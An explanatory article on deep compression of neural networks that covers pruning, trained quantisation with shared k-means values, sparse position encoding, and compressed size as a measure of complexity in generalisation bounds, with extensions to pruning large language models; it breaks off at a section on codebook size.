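# Deep compression (pruning, trained quantisation and Huffman coding) and its use in measuring how compressible trained networks are

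## What deep compression does and why compressed size matters

Deep compression shrinks a trained neural network to a small fraction of its original file size while keeping its predictions about as accurate. In *Deep Compression*, Han, Mao and Dally (2015) applied it to four image-recognition networks and made them 35 to 49 times smaller with no measured loss of accuracy. They wanted large networks to run on phones. Other researchers later used the same procedure to estimate a network's complexity from the number of bits it still needs after compression. Learning theory ties complexity to performance on new data.

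### Weights, layers and errors

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers (for the first layer, the pixels of an image), multiplies them by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function to each sum and passes the results to the next layer. In a fully connected layer, every input has a separate weight for every output, so a layer with 784 inputs and 300 outputs has 235,200 weights. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights across the image and reuses them at every position, so it needs far fewer weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the error on a set of labelled examples.

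Software has traditionally stored each weight as a 32-bit (four-byte) floating-point number, so AlexNet, an image network with 61 million weights, takes up about 240 MB. Researchers on this subject often reuse a small set of networks and datasets, including AlexNet. The weight counts below for LeNet, AlexNet and VGG-16 come from *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (Han, Tran and colleagues, 2015).

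| Name | What it is |
|---|---|
| LeNet | Small networks for reading handwritten digits: LeNet-300-100 (fully connected, 267,000 weights) and LeNet-5 (convolutional, 431,000 weights) |
| AlexNet | Winner of the 2012 ImageNet competition, with 61 million weights |
| VGG-16 | A deeper image network from 2014, with 138 million weights |
| MobileNet | A family of compact networks that Google researchers designed for phones in 2017, with about 4 million weights in the standard version |
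| MNIST | 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 of them for training |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 very small colour photographs in ten categories, 50,000 of them for training |
| ImageNet | Photographs in 1,000 categories; the usual version has 1.2 million for training and 50,000 for validation |

The training error of a network is the share of its training examples that it gets wrong. The test error is the share it gets wrong among examples that played no part in training. LeNet-5 misreads 0.80% of the MNIST test digits, which is 80 out of 10,000. In symbols, which Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, set out in full, a network $h$ has training error

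$$\hat L(h)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(h(x_i),y_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its correct label, $n$ the number of training examples, and $\ell$ equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The true error $L(h)$ is the average of the same quantity over every example that the source of the data could produce. Nobody can compute $L(h)$ directly, and the test error serves as an estimate of it. The difference $L(h)-\hat L(h)$ is the generalisation gap. A network with a large gap has overfitted: it has picked up accidents of its training set that do not recur elsewhere.

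### The three steps

Pruning sets the smallest weights to zero and retrains the rest. Trained quantisation then makes the remaining weights in each layer share a small set of values, which further training adjusts. Finally, Huffman coding stores the resulting numbers using short bit patterns for common ones and longer patterns for rare ones.

Pruning and quantisation lose information. Once pruning sets a weight of 0.013 to zero, or quantisation moves it to a shared value of 0.02, the file no longer records the original value. Huffman coding is lossless, so anyone with the code table can recover the pruned and quantised weights exactly. The procedure therefore produces a new network close to the original, then encodes the new network exactly. Its compressed size is the total number of bits needed to rebuild it, including those that record the positions of the nonzero weights and which values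 they share.

### The original motive: storage and energy

In 2015, Apple's App Store did not let users download apps over 100 MB without Wi-Fi. AlexNet alone was more than twice that size, and VGG-16 was 552 MB. Han and his co-authors write that at companies such as Baidu and Facebook, a feature that added 100 MB to an app would face much more scrutiny than one that added 10 MB.

Energy was the other half of the case. A processor keeps a little fast memory on its own chip (SRAM) and a great deal more on separate chips (DRAM). For chips made with 45-nanometre technology, Han and colleagues give a cost of 5 picojoules to read 32 bits from SRAM and 640 picojoules to read them from DRAM. Adding two 32-bit numbers costs 0.9 picojoules. Fetching a weight from DRAM thus takes some 700 times the energy of an addition. They work out the consequence for a network with a billion connections that processes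 20 images a second:

$$20 \times 10^{9} \times 640\ \text{pJ} = 12.8\ \text{W}$$

That much power is needed for memory access alone, and it is far more than a phone can supply. By the same arithmetic, reading every AlexNet weight once takes about 39 millijoules from DRAM, compared with 0.3 from SRAM. Compression reduced AlexNet to 6.9 MB, small enough to keep in SRAM on the chip.

The measured saving was more modest. Standard software could not look up shared weights, so the benchmarks covered only pruning, and only in the fully connected layers. When a device handled one image at a time, the pruned layers used 3 to 7 times less energy than the originals. When it handled 64 images together, the pruned layers were slower in most cases. For AlexNet's largest layer, a graphics processor took 19.8 microseconds per image before pruning and 94.6 after. Batching lets the processor fetch a weight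 once and use it for many images, which already removes many of the memory reads that pruning was meant to reduce.

The energy needed to read from DRAM has hardly changed since. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (Lee and Bruck, 2026) compares published figures for 45-nanometre and 7-nanometre chips. The energy used by a 32-bit floating-point operation fell from 3.7 to 1.31 picojoules, while a 64-bit read from ordinary DRAM stayed at about 1,300 picojoules (twice the 640 for 32 bits). The high-bandwidth memory in AI accelerators uses less, at 250 to 450 picojoules. Lee works for a memory manufacturer, but the figures come from earlier work by others, including Google.

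Keeping the whole network on the chip has worked less well for large language models. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) recounts how two chip companies, Cerebras and Groq, built processors that relied on SRAM alone, but had to add external DRAM because language models soon outgrew them. The paper also describes the phase in which these models write text, one token at a time, as limited by memory rather than by arithmetic. Using fewer bits per weight still reduces the amount of data to move, whether or not the model fits on one chip.

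### Compressed size as a measure of complexity

AlexNet has about fifty weights for every image in its training set. Classical statistics suggests that a model with so many weights is at high risk of overfitting, and networks of this kind can overfit. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that standard image networks reach perfect training accuracy even on randomly assigned labels, where performance on new data can be no better than guessing. Yet the same architectures do well on new images after training on real labels. The number of weights is the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference, but the number of bits needed to describe the trained weights might.

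To make that precise one needs a code, that is, a rule agreed in advance for turning strings of bits into objects. The description length of an object under a code is the length of the shortest string that the code turns into that object. A prefix code is one in which no codeword is the beginning of another. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, illustrate it with four codewords: 0 for the symbol 1, 10 for 2, 110 for 3 and 111 for 4. The string 0111100 can then only mean 1421, because a reader going from left to right always knows where a codeword stops. This convenience has a price. Short codewords use up the supply, and the lengths $l_1, l_2, \ldots$ of a prefix code must satisfy the Kraft inequality

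$$\sum_i 2^{-l_i}\le 1.$$

It follows that a prefix code can describe at most $2^k$ objects in $k$ bits or fewer.

That limit is what connects a short description to memorisation. Suppose someone labels $n$ images at random from $C$ categories. There are $C^n$ possible labellings, and any one network agrees completely with only one of them. The networks with descriptions of at most $k$ bits can therefore match at most $2^k$ labellings between them, and the chance that any of them fits the random labels perfectly is at most

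$$\frac{2^k}{C^n}=2^{\,k-n\log_2 C}.$$

MNIST has 60,000 training images and ten digit classes, so storing its training labels one by one takes $n\log_2 C$, or about 199,000 bits. If a network with a 100,000-bit description predicts every training label correctly, it cannot have stored them all this way. It must use some regularity in the images, and regularities tend to carry over to new images. Later work turns this argument into guarantees on test error.

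The argument requires the code to be fixed before anyone sees the data. If the code were chosen afterwards, a single bit could stand for whichever network training had produced. The compressed sizes also have to be small enough, and those from the original deep compression are not. The ImageNet training labels amount to about 12 million bits, or 1.5 MB, so AlexNet, compressed to 6.9 MB, could still hold all of them four times over. Compressed LeNet-5 takes 44 KB and the MNIST labels take 25 KB, so by this crude count memorisation is still possible after a 39-fold reduction.

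Code lengths can also be read as probabilities. Giving an object a codeword of length $L$ amounts to giving it probability $2^{-L}$, up to rounding, so a compression scheme for networks implicitly treats networks with shorter codes as more likely. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses this correspondence to turn a measure of complexity into a prior, a probability distribution over predictors. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) builds on the same theory for transformers, the architecture behind language models.

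Entropy is the limit on what such codes can achieve on average. If a source emits symbol $x$ with probability $p_x$, its entropy is

$$H=\sum_x p_x\log_2\frac{1}{p_x}.$$

Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that the best prefix code needs an average of between $H$ and $H+1$ bits per symbol. If the four symbols above have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy $H$ is 1.75 bits. The code with lengths 1, 2, 3 and 3 averages exactly 1.75 bits per symbol, while a fixed-length code would need 2.

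The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the object and then halts. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant, because a program in one language can include a translator for another. Kolmogorov complexity is defined for a single object, whereas entropy is defined for a source of symbols, and the two can differ greatly. For example, the frequencies of the digits of π look like those of random digits, so a code based on frequencies saves nothing, yet a short program can print any number of them.

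No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every input. Shorter descriptions give tighter upper bounds, but in general one can't know that the latest description is the shortest. A compressed network file and a fixed decompression program together describe the network's weights, so the Kolmogorov complexity of those weights is at most the size of the file plus a constant. The complexity may be far smaller than this bound. For example, weights taken straight from a random-number generator would hardly compress under deep compression, although the generator's program and starting seed describe them completely. Because pruning and quantisation change the weights, the bound applies only to the compressed network, and the original may be much more complex.

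### Early history

Both uses of compression are older than deep learning. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), Le Cun, Denker and Solla pruned a network that read handwritten digits. They used second derivatives to estimate how much deleting each weight would raise the training error, removed the weights that mattered least, and retrained the network. They could delete about 1,500 of its 2,578 adjustable parameters with almost no change in performance on training or test data. They also aimed to improve generalisation, and argued that a network that can be described in few bits is more likely to generalise because it has presumably extracted the essence of the data and dropped the redundancy. Hassibi and Stork refined the method in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1992) and reported that earlier criteria often removed the wrong weights. Deep compression went back to deleting weights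 of small magnitude, which takes less computation.

For the link between short descriptions and generalisation Le Cun and his co-authors pointed to Jorma Rissanen, who had proposed the minimum description length principle in 1978. As Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, explains it, the simplest version selects the hypothesis $H$ that minimises

$$L(H)+L(D\mid H),$$

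the bits needed to describe the hypothesis plus the bits needed to describe the data $D$ with its help. Take a scatter of points and a choice of polynomials to fit them. A straight line is cheap to describe but leaves large deviations to record. A polynomial of high enough degree passes through every point and leaves no deviations, at the cost of a long list of coefficients. The minimum usually lies somewhere between. Grünwald also names the weak spot, which is that $L(H)$ can be large under one code and small under another. Rissanen spent much of his later work trying to remove that arbitrariness.

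Hinton and van Camp applied the principle to neural networks in 1993, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. They imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the training inputs, but only the sender has the correct outputs. The sender transmits the weights of a trained network and then a correction for each example. They argue that a network generalises well if its weights contain much less information than the outputs do. Compressed AlexNet does not meet this condition. They considered quantising the weights, so that a value with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, but found this awkward for training because the number of bits has no smooth derivative. Instead, they added random noise to the weights and counted fewer bits for a weight that tolerated more noise. Deep compression avoids the difficulty by quantising a network that is already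 trained.

For most of the following decades, engineers compressed networks to save memory, while theorists worked largely separately on measures of complexity that might explain generalisation. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues combined the two by compressing networks in the style of Han, Mao and Dally and using the compressed size as the measure of complexity. They also subtracted from this size a correction for structure that the compression does not exploit, much of which is the tolerance to noise that Hinton and van Camp had used.

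## Removing small weights and storing the positions of the rest

Deep compression begins with a pruning method that Han and colleagues had published earlier in 2015. The method takes a network trained in the usual way and zeroes every weight whose absolute value is below a threshold. It also makes a mask, a table of the same shape as the weights, with a 1 for each kept weight and a 0 for each removed one. Training then resumes, and the mask blocks any update to the removed weights.

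Most of the gain comes from retraining. Without it, pruning could remove about half of AlexNet's weights with no loss of accuracy. With retraining, in several rounds, pruning could remove eight out of nine. Retraining starts the remaining weights from their trained values, because the layers of a network have adapted to one another and a pruned layer that restarts from random values does worse. Before pruning, almost all weights in AlexNet's first fully connected layer lay between −0.015 and 0.015, with a single peak at zero. Pruning removed the middle of this distribution, and retraining spread the rest into two humps extending to about ±0.025.

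A single aggressive round of pruning reduced the number of weights in AlexNet 5-fold without loss of accuracy, and repeated pruning and retraining raised this to 9-fold. Accuracy fell sharply beyond 10-fold. The retraining took 173 hours, compared with 75 for the original training.

Training usually includes a penalty on large weights. Penalising their absolute values (L1) pushes more of them close to zero and gave better accuracy right after pruning, but penalising their squares (L2) gave better accuracy after retraining, so L2 was the better choice overall. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training to limit overfitting, should be milder in a pruned network because it has less capacity to overfit. Han and colleagues multiply the dropout rate by the square root of the share of weights kept, so a layer that keeps 9% of its weights goes from a rate of 0.5 to 0.15.

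### How much to remove from each layer

Each layer has its own threshold, which is the standard deviation of the layer's weights times a "quality parameter" that the user picks. If the weights followed a normal distribution, a parameter of 1.7 would keep about 9% of them and a parameter of 0.2 about 84%.

Han and colleagues pruned AlexNet one layer at a time and measured the accuracy. Accuracy fell sooner when they pruned convolutional layers than fully connected ones, and the first convolutional layer was the most sensitive. They suspect this is because its input has only three channels (red, green and blue), which leaves less redundancy than in later layers. They therefore gave it the lowest pruning threshold, and it kept 84% of its weights. The two largest fully connected layers kept 9% each, and the whole network kept 11%.

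Keeping a large share of the first layer's weights adds very little to the total. The layer has only 35,000 weights, so those that remain make up less than half a percent of the 6.7 million left in the network. The two largest layers hold about 55 million of the original 61 million weights, so they largely determine the total.

### Letting removed weights return

A weight can look redundant only because another weight does the same job. If pruning removes the other one, the first becomes essential, and if both are gone, a fixed mask offers no way back. Guo, Yao and Chen built their method around this objection. In *Dynamic Network Surgery for Efficient DNNs* (Guo, Yao and Chen, 2016), a removed weight keeps a hidden value that training continues to update. With $W$ for the weights of a layer, $T$ for its mask and $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry, the network computes its predictions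 with $W\odot T$, but the update applies to all of $W$:

$$W_{ij}\leftarrow W_{ij}-\beta\,\frac{\partial L(W\odot T)}{\partial (W_{ij}T_{ij})}$$

Here $L$ is the training loss and $\beta$ the step size. The derivative measures how the loss would respond if the weight at that position moved away from zero. If the loss keeps favouring such a move, the hidden value grows until the weight comes back into use, which Guo and colleagues call splicing. Two thresholds $a<b$ govern the mask:

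$$T_{ij}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } |W_{ij}|<a\\ \text{unchanged} & \text{if } a\le |W_{ij}|<b\\ 1 & \text{if } |W_{ij}|\ge b\end{cases}$$

The band between $a$ and $b$ stops weights near the boundary from being removed and restored at every step. Mask updates also become less frequent as training goes on, so the mask eventually stops changing.

The table compares the share of AlexNet's weights that each method kept.

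| Layer | Weights | Han and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 35,000 | 84% | 53.8% |
| Convolutional 2 | 307,000 | 38% | 40.6% |
| Convolutional 3 | 885,000 | 35% | 29.0% |
| Convolutional 4 | 664,000 | 37% | 32.3% |
| Convolutional 5 | 443,000 | 37% | 32.5% |
| Fully connected 1 | 38 million | 9% | 3.7% |
| Fully connected 2 | 17 million | 9% | 6.6% |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 million | 25% | 4.6% |
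| Total | 61 million | 11% | 5.7% |

Dynamic Network Surgery cut the number of weights in AlexNet by a factor of 17.7, and it needed about 140 passes through the training data where the earlier method needed at least 960. On LeNet-5 the reduction was 108-fold. These factors compare numbers of weights, so they don't measure the reduction in bits. The two AlexNet experiments started from different copies of the network. The copy that Guo and colleagues pruned went from 43.42% error to 43.09%, while the other stayed at about 42.8%. Neither lost accuracy, but the less heavily pruned network was slightly more accurate.

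It is hard to tell from this comparison how much of the gain comes from letting weights return, because the training schedules also differed. More direct evidence comes from a toy network with 21 connections, where some connections in the final version had been cut early on and then restored. Whatever the cause, fewer remaining weights mean a shorter description, and Zhou and colleagues chose Dynamic Network Surgery when they compressed LeNet-5 to obtain a guarantee on its test error, keeping 1.5% of its weights.

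### Storing the positions

The surviving weights must be stored with their positions. The standard format, compressed sparse row, uses three lists: the nonzero values, read row by row; the column number of each; and the point in these lists at which each row begins. For $a$ nonzero values in $n$ rows, this takes $2a+n+1$ numbers. The first layer of LeNet-300-100 has 235,200 weights in 300 rows. Pruning keeps 8% of them, so storing the layer takes 37,933 numbers. If pruning removed only half the weights, storing the layer would take 235,501 numbers, slightly more than without pruning.

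Column numbers also take up space. A row in the largest layer of VGG-16 has 25,088 entries, so each column number needs 15 bits. But the layer keeps only about 4% of its weights, so the gap between one kept weight and the next averages 25 positions and usually fits in 5 bits. Han and colleagues therefore store the gaps instead of the column numbers. They describe 8-bit gaps for convolutional layers and 5-bit gaps for fully connected ones, although their detailed results list 4 bits for every layer of AlexNet and 5 for the other networks.

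Sometimes a gap is too long for its field. The encoder then inserts a filler zero, an extra entry with the value 0, at the furthest position it can reach and counts on from there. Take a row of 24 weights in which only four survive: 0.21 at position 3, −0.17 at position 5, 0.30 at position 18 and −0.12 at position 19. The gaps are 3, 2, 13 and 1. Three bits can express gaps from 1 to 8, so the gap of 13 has to become 8 plus 5:

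| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored gap | 3 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Stored value | 0.21 | −0.17 | 0 (filler) | 0.30 | −0.12 |
| Position (running sum of gaps) | 3 | 5 | 13 | 18 | 19 |

A decoder adds up the gaps and writes each value at the position it reaches. The filler writes a zero where there was already one, so it only takes up space. If each value also takes 5 bits, as it will after quantisation, the row needs 5 × (3 + 5) = 40 bits, compared with 120 for storing all 24 values. In such a short row, plain 5-bit column numbers would also take 40 bits. With the 15-bit column numbers of the VGG-16 layer, the same four weights would take 80 bits.

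The width of the gap field is a compromise between long gaps and many fillers. Macko and Boža (2025), in *MACKO*, use the same scheme for language models and work out the expected number of fillers. If a layer keeps a share $d$ of its weights at random positions and each gap has $b$ bits, the number of fillers per kept weight is

$$\frac{z}{1-z},\qquad z=(1-d)^{2^b}.$$

For a layer that keeps 9% of its weights, 4-bit gaps lead to about 28 fillers for every 100 kept weights, and 5-bit gaps to about 5. With 5-bit values, each kept weight takes an average of 11.6 bits with 4-bit gaps and 10.5 with 5-bit gaps, including fillers, so the 5-bit gaps take less space overall. These figures are estimates that assume random positions, and real positions are not random. In LeNet-300-100, for example, the kept weights of the first layer cluster on pixels near the centre of the image, where the digits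 are.

A fixed-width field for the gaps wastes space at very high sparsity. Guo and colleagues kept 0.7% of the weights in the largest layer of LeNet-5. By the same formula, storing that layer with 5-bit gaps would take about four fillers for every real weight. Zhou and colleagues instead used arithmetic coding for the gaps, which gives common gaps fewer bits than rare ones.

Positions also take up a larger share of the file as the weights are stored in fewer bits. Han and colleagues first put the overhead of the positions at 15.6%, because a 5-bit gap adds 5 bits to each 32-bit weight. Once quantisation cuts each weight to about 5 bits, the positions take up roughly half the file.

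People usually prune language models less, so storing the positions can take more space than pruning saves. Macko and Boža pair 16-bit values with 4-bit gaps. At 20% sparsity, their version of Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, takes 13.77 GB, slightly more than the 13.59 GB of the unpruned model. At 50% it takes 8.87 GB and generates text about 1.5 times as fast. A simpler alternative is a bitmask, which uses one bit per original weight to mark whether that weight was kept. At these precisions a bitmask is smaller than gap coding until sparsity reaches about 77%, but graphics processors read it inefficiently.

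### Choosing by magnitude or by second derivatives

A small weight can still matter a great deal if the loss is very sensitive to it. The older criterion of Le Cun, Denker and Solla accounts for this. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, derive it from the standard approximation for a small change $\Delta w$ in the weights:

$$\Delta L\approx g^\top\Delta w+\tfrac12\,\Delta w^\top H\,\Delta w$$

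Here $g$ holds the slopes of the loss and $H$ its second derivatives. In a trained network the slopes are close to zero, so the first term drops out. If one also ignores interactions between weights, removing weight $i$ means a change of $-w_i$, and the loss rises by about

$$s_i=\tfrac12 H_{ii}w_i^2.$$

Suppose one weight is 0.1 with $H_{ii}=50$ and another is 0.5 with $H_{ii}=0.4$. Their scores are 0.25 and 0.05. Magnitude pruning would remove the first weight, and the second-derivative criterion would remove the second. The two criteria rank the weights in the same order when $H_{ii}$ is the same for all of them.

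Hassibi and Stork also accounted for the interactions, which requires the whole of $H$. For AlexNet, $H$ has 61 million rows and 61 million columns. Even the diagonal normally takes extra computation. Jang and colleagues avoid this by approximating $H_{ii}$ with the running average of each weight's squared slope, which Adam, a widely used training algorithm, already keeps.

They tested the criteria on OPT-125M, a small language model, at 90% sparsity with retraining. They measured perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles, where lower is better. A perplexity of 44 means that the predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 44 equally likely tokens.

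| Criterion | Separate threshold per layer | One threshold for the whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 47.62 | 54.79 |
| Slope times weight | 56.32 | 54.30 |
| Second derivative | 44.49 | 43.84 |

Pruning by magnitude is only slightly worse than pruning by second derivatives when each layer has its own threshold. It does much worse with a single threshold for the whole network, because typical weight sizes differ between matrices. Even at 70% overall sparsity, a single magnitude threshold removed nearly all the weights from some attention matrices (which let the model combine information from different positions in the text) and left others relatively dense. Overall sparsity may not reveal this damage, so it helps to check the share of weights kept in every layer.

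### Pruning language models

Retraining a model with billions of weights long seemed too expensive, so the usual methods prune in one shot. They run a small sample of text through the model and handle one layer at a time, looking for sparse weights $W'$ that reproduce the output of the original weights $W$ on the layer's inputs $X$:

$$\min_{W'}\ \lVert WX-W'X\rVert^2$$

*LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) describes the two standard methods, SparseGPT and Wanda. SparseGPT, from 2023, uses second derivatives of the layer-wise error to adjust the surviving weights after pruning. It removed 50–60% of the weights of models with about 175 billion parameters in under 4.5 hours, with little increase in perplexity. Wanda multiplies each weight's magnitude by the size of the inputs it receives and removes the weights with the lowest scores, without adjusting the others. For the layer-wise error, ranking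 weights by $\tfrac12H_{ii}w_i^2$ gives the same order. *ROSE* (2026) reorders SparseGPT's one-shot pruning procedure and gets lower perplexity at most sparsity levels.

Layer-wise pruning methods deteriorate quickly beyond 50–60% sparsity. In *The Unseen Frontier*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the layer-wise objective. They argue that small errors accumulate from one layer to the next, that earlier layers stay fixed when later ones change, and that closely matching the old outputs is not the user's ultimate goal. Their method, ELSA, optimises the model's actual prediction loss. It trains one copy of the weights, keeps a second copy sparse, and gradually forces the two to agree. With ELSA, Llama-2-7B at 90% sparsity reached a perplexity of 27 on the Wikipedia articles, compared with 249 for the best layer-wise method tested.

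Jang and colleagues then went back to the older recipe of pruning gradually while training continues. Their method, BEST, removes weights quickly at first and more slowly near the end, so that a run aiming for 90% sparsity has already reached 79% halfway through the pruning phase. They compared it with one-shot methods on Llama-2-7B, which has a perplexity of 5.47 before pruning:

| Method | 70% sparsity | 90% | 99% |
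|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude, no retraining | 44,000 | invalid | invalid |
| Wanda, no retraining | 69.91 | 9,313 | 640,000 |
| SparseGPT, no retraining | 26.02 | 1,514 | invalid |
| Magnitude, retrained | 7.72 | 13.18 | 50.40 |
| Wanda, retrained | 8.06 | 15.61 | 44.52 |
| SparseGPT, retrained | 7.74 | 13.41 | 35.53 |
| BEST | 7.52 | 11.60 | 19.67 |

If the model isn't retrained after pruning, the choice of which weights to remove decides whether it works at all. Retraining makes that choice much less important, and removing the smallest weights then does as well as SparseGPT up to 90% sparsity. Pruning gradually also helps. When Jang and colleagues applied their criterion in a single cut and then retrained, perplexity at 90% sparsity was 14.11, compared with 11.60 under the gradual schedule. A run at 95% sparsity took 10.3 hours on four GPUs. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) also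 finds that one-shot methods collapse at high sparsity. On OPT-1.3B at 90%, SparseGPT had a perplexity of 6,416, compared with 55 for the paper's own method.

Hardware makers have favoured a regular pattern called 2:4 sparsity, in which at most two of every four neighbouring weights are nonzero. Recent Nvidia processors can multiply such matrices at up to twice the normal rate. Storage shrinks by less because, as Qin (2026) counts it in *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, every kept value needs a 2-bit index. Four 4-bit weights therefore shrink from 16 bits to 12, the same as storing all four at 3 bits each. In Qin's tests, lowering the precision gave more accurate models than adding 2:4 sparsity at every storage budget. Two widely used open-source packages, vLLM and LLM Compressor, dropped support for the pattern in 2026 because few people used it. The pattern still helps once the precision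 is as low as the hardware supports. On one processor, a retrained 2:4 model in 8-bit format processed its input 27% faster than the dense version. *SpenseGPT* (2026) identifies the fixed 50% sparsity as the obstacle, since accuracy drops noticeably without extensive retraining.

### Signs of failure in pruned language models

*Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) tests language models at sparsities up to 99% and reports that many pruning methods either return a model with infinite perplexity or break down before they finish. Smaller models are harder to prune to such high sparsities.

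Some damage from pruning is easy to miss, because perplexity recovers before reasoning does. Qin pruned Llama-3.1-8B to the 2:4 pattern in 8-bit format. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 55% to 3%, and its perplexity rose from 6.4 to 17.8. Retraining on a billion tokens lowered perplexity to 8.25 but raised the score only to 31%. A version that other researchers had retrained on 13 billion tokens of different data had almost the same perplexity, 8.19, but scored 63%.

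The most heavily pruned models have similar weaknesses. Qwen3-8B, pruned with BEST, answered 76% of easy science questions correctly at 70% sparsity, 51% at 95% and 42% at 99%. Jang and colleagues also found that their pruned models were only slightly better than small dense models with about as many effective parameters.

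## Replacing weights by a few shared values and retraining them

Pruning leaves AlexNet with 6.7 million weights, each still stored as a separate 32-bit number. Trained quantisation replaces them with a few shared values, 256 in each of the five convolutional layers and 32 in each of the three fully connected layers. The file then stores a codebook of shared values for each layer and, for each weight, the index of its value in that codebook. An index takes 8 bits for a codebook of 256 values and 5 bits for one of 32.

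The whole network has at most 5 × 256 + 3 × 32 = 1,376 distinct nonzero values, which fit in 5.5 KB. Nearly all the rest of the file records where each value goes.

### Clustering the weights

Han and colleagues choose the shared values by k-means clustering, a standard way to sort numbers into $k$ groups. Each group $C_i$ has a centroid $c_i$, which becomes the shared value, and the aim is to minimise the total squared distance between the weights and their centroids:

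$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{w\in C_i}(w-c_i)^2$$

The algorithm starts with $k$ guesses for the centroids. It assigns every weight to the nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the average of its weights, and repeats the two steps until the assignments stop changing. Neither step can increase the total squared distance between the weights and their centroids, so the algorithm always converges, though it may not find the best grouping.

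An earlier method, HashedNets, also made weights share values, but it grouped the weights with a hash function before training. Deep compression groups them after training, so the shared values can stay close to the trained weights.

In a Stanford lecture, Han (2017), in *Efficient Methods and Hardware for Deep Learning*, went through the original paper's example, a layer with four inputs and four outputs. The table gives each weight $W_{ij}$, followed by the index $I_{ij}$ of the group that k-means puts it in:

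| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2.09 (group 3) | −0.98 (group 0) | 1.48 (group 2) | 0.09 (group 1) |
| Row 2 | 0.05 (group 1) | −0.14 (group 1) | −1.08 (group 0) | 2.12 (group 3) |
| Row 3 | −0.91 (group 0) | 1.92 (group 3) | 0 (group 1) | −1.03 (group 0) |
| Row 4 | 1.87 (group 3) | 0 (group 1) | 1.53 (group 2) | 1.49 (group 2) |

The weights 2.09, 2.12, 1.92 and 1.87 form group 3, and their average, 2.00, is the group's centroid. The centroids of groups 2, 1 and 0 are 1.50, 0.00 and −1.00. The file stores only these four centroids and the index of each weight's group.

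If a layer has $n$ weights of $b$ bits each and $k$ shared values, the compression rate is

$$r=\frac{nb}{n\log_2 k+kb}$$

which for this example gives

$$\frac{16\times 32}{16\times 2+4\times 32}=\frac{512}{160}=3.2.$$

The codebook uses 128 of the 160 bits here. In a large layer its share is negligible, and the compression rate approaches $b/\log_2 k$, or 6.4 for 5-bit indices.

Small layers gain much less. The first layer of LeNet-5 has 500 weights, and pruning keeps about 330 of them. Han and colleagues used 8-bit indices there, which allows 256 shared values for 330 weights. The codebook takes about 8,200 bits, compared with 2,600 for the indices. With the positions of the remaining weights included, the layer still takes up 78.5% of its original size.

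### Retraining the shared values

Replacing 1.87 by 2.00 changes what the layer computes, so training continues after the clustering to repair the damage. It now adjusts the shared values instead of the individual weights. Moving a centroid moves every weight in its group by the same amount, so the slope of the loss $L$ with respect to the centroid is the sum of the slopes for those weights:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial c_k}=\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}\,\mathbb 1(I_{ij}=k)$$

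The factor $\mathbb 1(I_{ij}=k)$ is 1 if the weight belongs to group $k$ and 0 otherwise. The table shows one update of the example, with a step size of 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Group | Shared value | Slopes of the weights in the group | Sum | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.00 | −0.03, 0.12, 0.02, −0.07 | 0.04 | 1.96 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.03, 0.01, −0.02 | 0.02 | 1.48 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.02, −0.01, 0.01, 0.04, −0.02 | 0.04 | −0.04 |
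| 0 | −1.00 | −0.01, −0.02, −0.01, 0.01 | −0.03 | −0.97 |

In group 3, one weight has a slope of 0.12 and another has a slope of −0.07. If they were trained separately, the first would decrease and the second would increase. Because they share a value, they must change together, and their slopes mostly cancel out.

The indices stay fixed during this retraining. Some later methods also let weights change groups. These methods need a smooth approximation of the clustering, because the choice of the nearest centroid has no useful derivative. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, still offers the original version as "weight clustering".

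### Placing the first centroids

K-means can produce different groupings depending on the initial centroids, so Han and colleagues compared three ways to place them. Random placement uses $k$ randomly chosen weights as the centroids. Density-based placement puts equal numbers of weights between neighbouring centroids. Linear placement spaces the centroids evenly from the smallest weight to the largest.

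Random placement puts most centroids in the two peaks that pruning and retraining leave in the weight distribution, one on either side of zero. Density-based placement does the same but spreads them slightly more. Both methods put few or no centroids near the extremes. Linear placement gave the highest accuracy at every setting from 2 to 8 bits except 3 bits.

Han and colleagues attribute this to the large weights, which are rare but matter more to the network's output. Suppose a layer has four weights of 0.01, five of 0.03 and one of 0.10, and they must share two values. If the centroids start at 0.01 and 0.03, the large weight joins the second group, whose centroid moves to 0.042. The algorithm stops there, with the large weight reduced by more than half. If the centroids start at the two extremes, 0.01 and 0.10, the large weight keeps its own value and the other nine share 0.021. The total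 squared error is also lower, 0.0009 instead of 0.0041. Choosing two of the ten weights at random as starting centroids would include the large weight only one time in five.

### How few values are enough

Han and colleagues tried several codebook sizes on AlexNet. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the network's first choice is wrong, and top-5 error is the share for which none of its first five choices is correct.

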